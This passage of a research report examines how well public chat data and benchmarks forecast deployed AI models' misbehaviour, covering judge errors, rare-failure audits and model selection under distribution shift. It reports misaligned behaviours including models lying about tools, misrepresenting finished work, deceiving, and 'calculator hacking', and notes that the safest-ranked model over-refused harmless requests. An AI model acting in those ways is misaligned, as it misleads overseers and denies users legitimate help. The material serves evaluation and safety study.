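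Williams and colleagues tested whether public data could replace a company's private traffic by repeating the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the 2023–2024 collection that the LENS study also used. They generated new final replies with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with those models' real rates.

The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, whose public prompts were two to three years old, and 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI traffic. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The older prompts were therefore still useful for rough estimates, even though user prompts had changed a great deal, but they were much less useful for deciding which of two similar models was safer.

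Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which the judge used to detect misaligned behaviour. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for those behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. The correlation between WildChat and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An evaluator could use such a forecast to tell a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a million, but usually not to check whether a behaviour stays below a limit of, say, 20 per 100,000.

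The errors were largest for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other behaviours. That figure can't be on the same scale as their average error of 3.6-fold across all misaligned behaviours, which include these six, so its exact size is hard to interpret. It makes sense that the errors were larger for these behaviours, since about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and few conversations resembled agent work.

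They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97). But this compares one test with another, and both could be measuring general quality. There was no real traffic from the other companies to check either ranking against.

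### Errors that the comparison can miss

OpenAI used the same judges before and after release, so the study compares two flagged rates, and errors common to both can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a behaviour has a simulated rate of 1 per 100,000 replies and a real rate of 10 per 100,000, and the judge wrongly flags another 20 per 100,000 each time. The flagged rates are then 21 and 30, so a tenfold error looks like a 1.4-fold one. OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier system cards, but the judges rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and future models may reason less openly.

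OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate with weights, but this still requires old conversations that can trigger the failure.

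Old conversations may not predict how a new model will behave in deployment if it has new tools or abilities. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from fairly similar releases and don't show that the method works after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Even with familiar tools, a new model may misbehave in a way that no existing category covers. The researchers therefore used an automated audit to search the replies for unfamiliar problems. GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, and a test on a simulation of that model showed that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new.

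From this, the researchers concluded that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misalignment more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain 20 examples on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. The conclusion assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least 10 times. Calculator hacking is the only known case that tests this assumption, and it was relatively common.

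### Choosing the safest model from a test

Developers also use tests to choose between models, which requires only that the models rank in the same order in deployment. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much harm a wrong choice adds. They used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from the public benchmark HELM Safety, and counted a response as harmful if either of two judges flagged it.

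They divided the requests into five parts, picked the model with the lowest harm rate on four of them, and measured its harm rate on the fifth. They then subtracted the lowest harm rate that any model had on the fifth part. The difference is how much higher the harm rate was because the model was chosen without seeing results on that part. They repeated this for many random groups of two, three and five models, and for all 44 together.

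When they divided the requests at random, the chosen model's harm rate on the final requests was on average 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the safest model's, depending on the number of models. When they held out whole categories, so that the final requests were of kinds missing from the first four parts, the average gap rose to between 4.5 and 11.3 points. In one run with pairs of models and held-out categories, the chosen model did harm on 23.0% of the final requests and the safer one on 18.7%.

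The gap between the chosen model's harm rate and the lowest rate found in hindsight can never be negative. Chance also widens it, especially with many models, because the model with the lowest rate may have been lucky. In the full group of 44, at least one model had no harmful responses in each held-out part, so the chosen model was always compared with a rate of zero. The random splits show roughly how large this effect is when the kinds of request stay the same. The increase in the gap when whole categories are held out is therefore better evidence of the effect of a shift than the gap itself.

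The size of that effect depends heavily on the data. Across all 44 models, the loss with held-out categories was 11.3 percentage points when a flag from either judge counted, but only 1.2 points under the GPT judge alone. Removing copyright requests, about a quarter of the benchmark, reduced the extra loss for pairs of models from 4.1 to 1.1 points. Bhatti and Vaddina tested seven sets of safety data, and only three met their preregistered criterion for a larger loss under shift. Three of the other four included models with no observed harm, which left little room for a large loss.

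The same shift could reverse a comparison between routing requests among several models and using just one. Bhatti and Vaddina trained a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to the model with the lowest predicted risk. Under random splits, the router's harm rate was 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. When whole categories of request were held out of training, it was 3.6 to 8.2 points higher, because much of the router's earlier success had come from recognising familiar categories. Under the shift, the router still did slightly less harm on average than a single model chosen without hindsight, mostly because it had learned to send every request to one model.

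Holding out whole categories is a more severe change than most product updates, and the study includes no production traffic, so its figures do not forecast the size of the effect in a real deployment. A low harm rate can also come with more refusals of harmless requests. The model with the lowest harm rate of the 44 refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.
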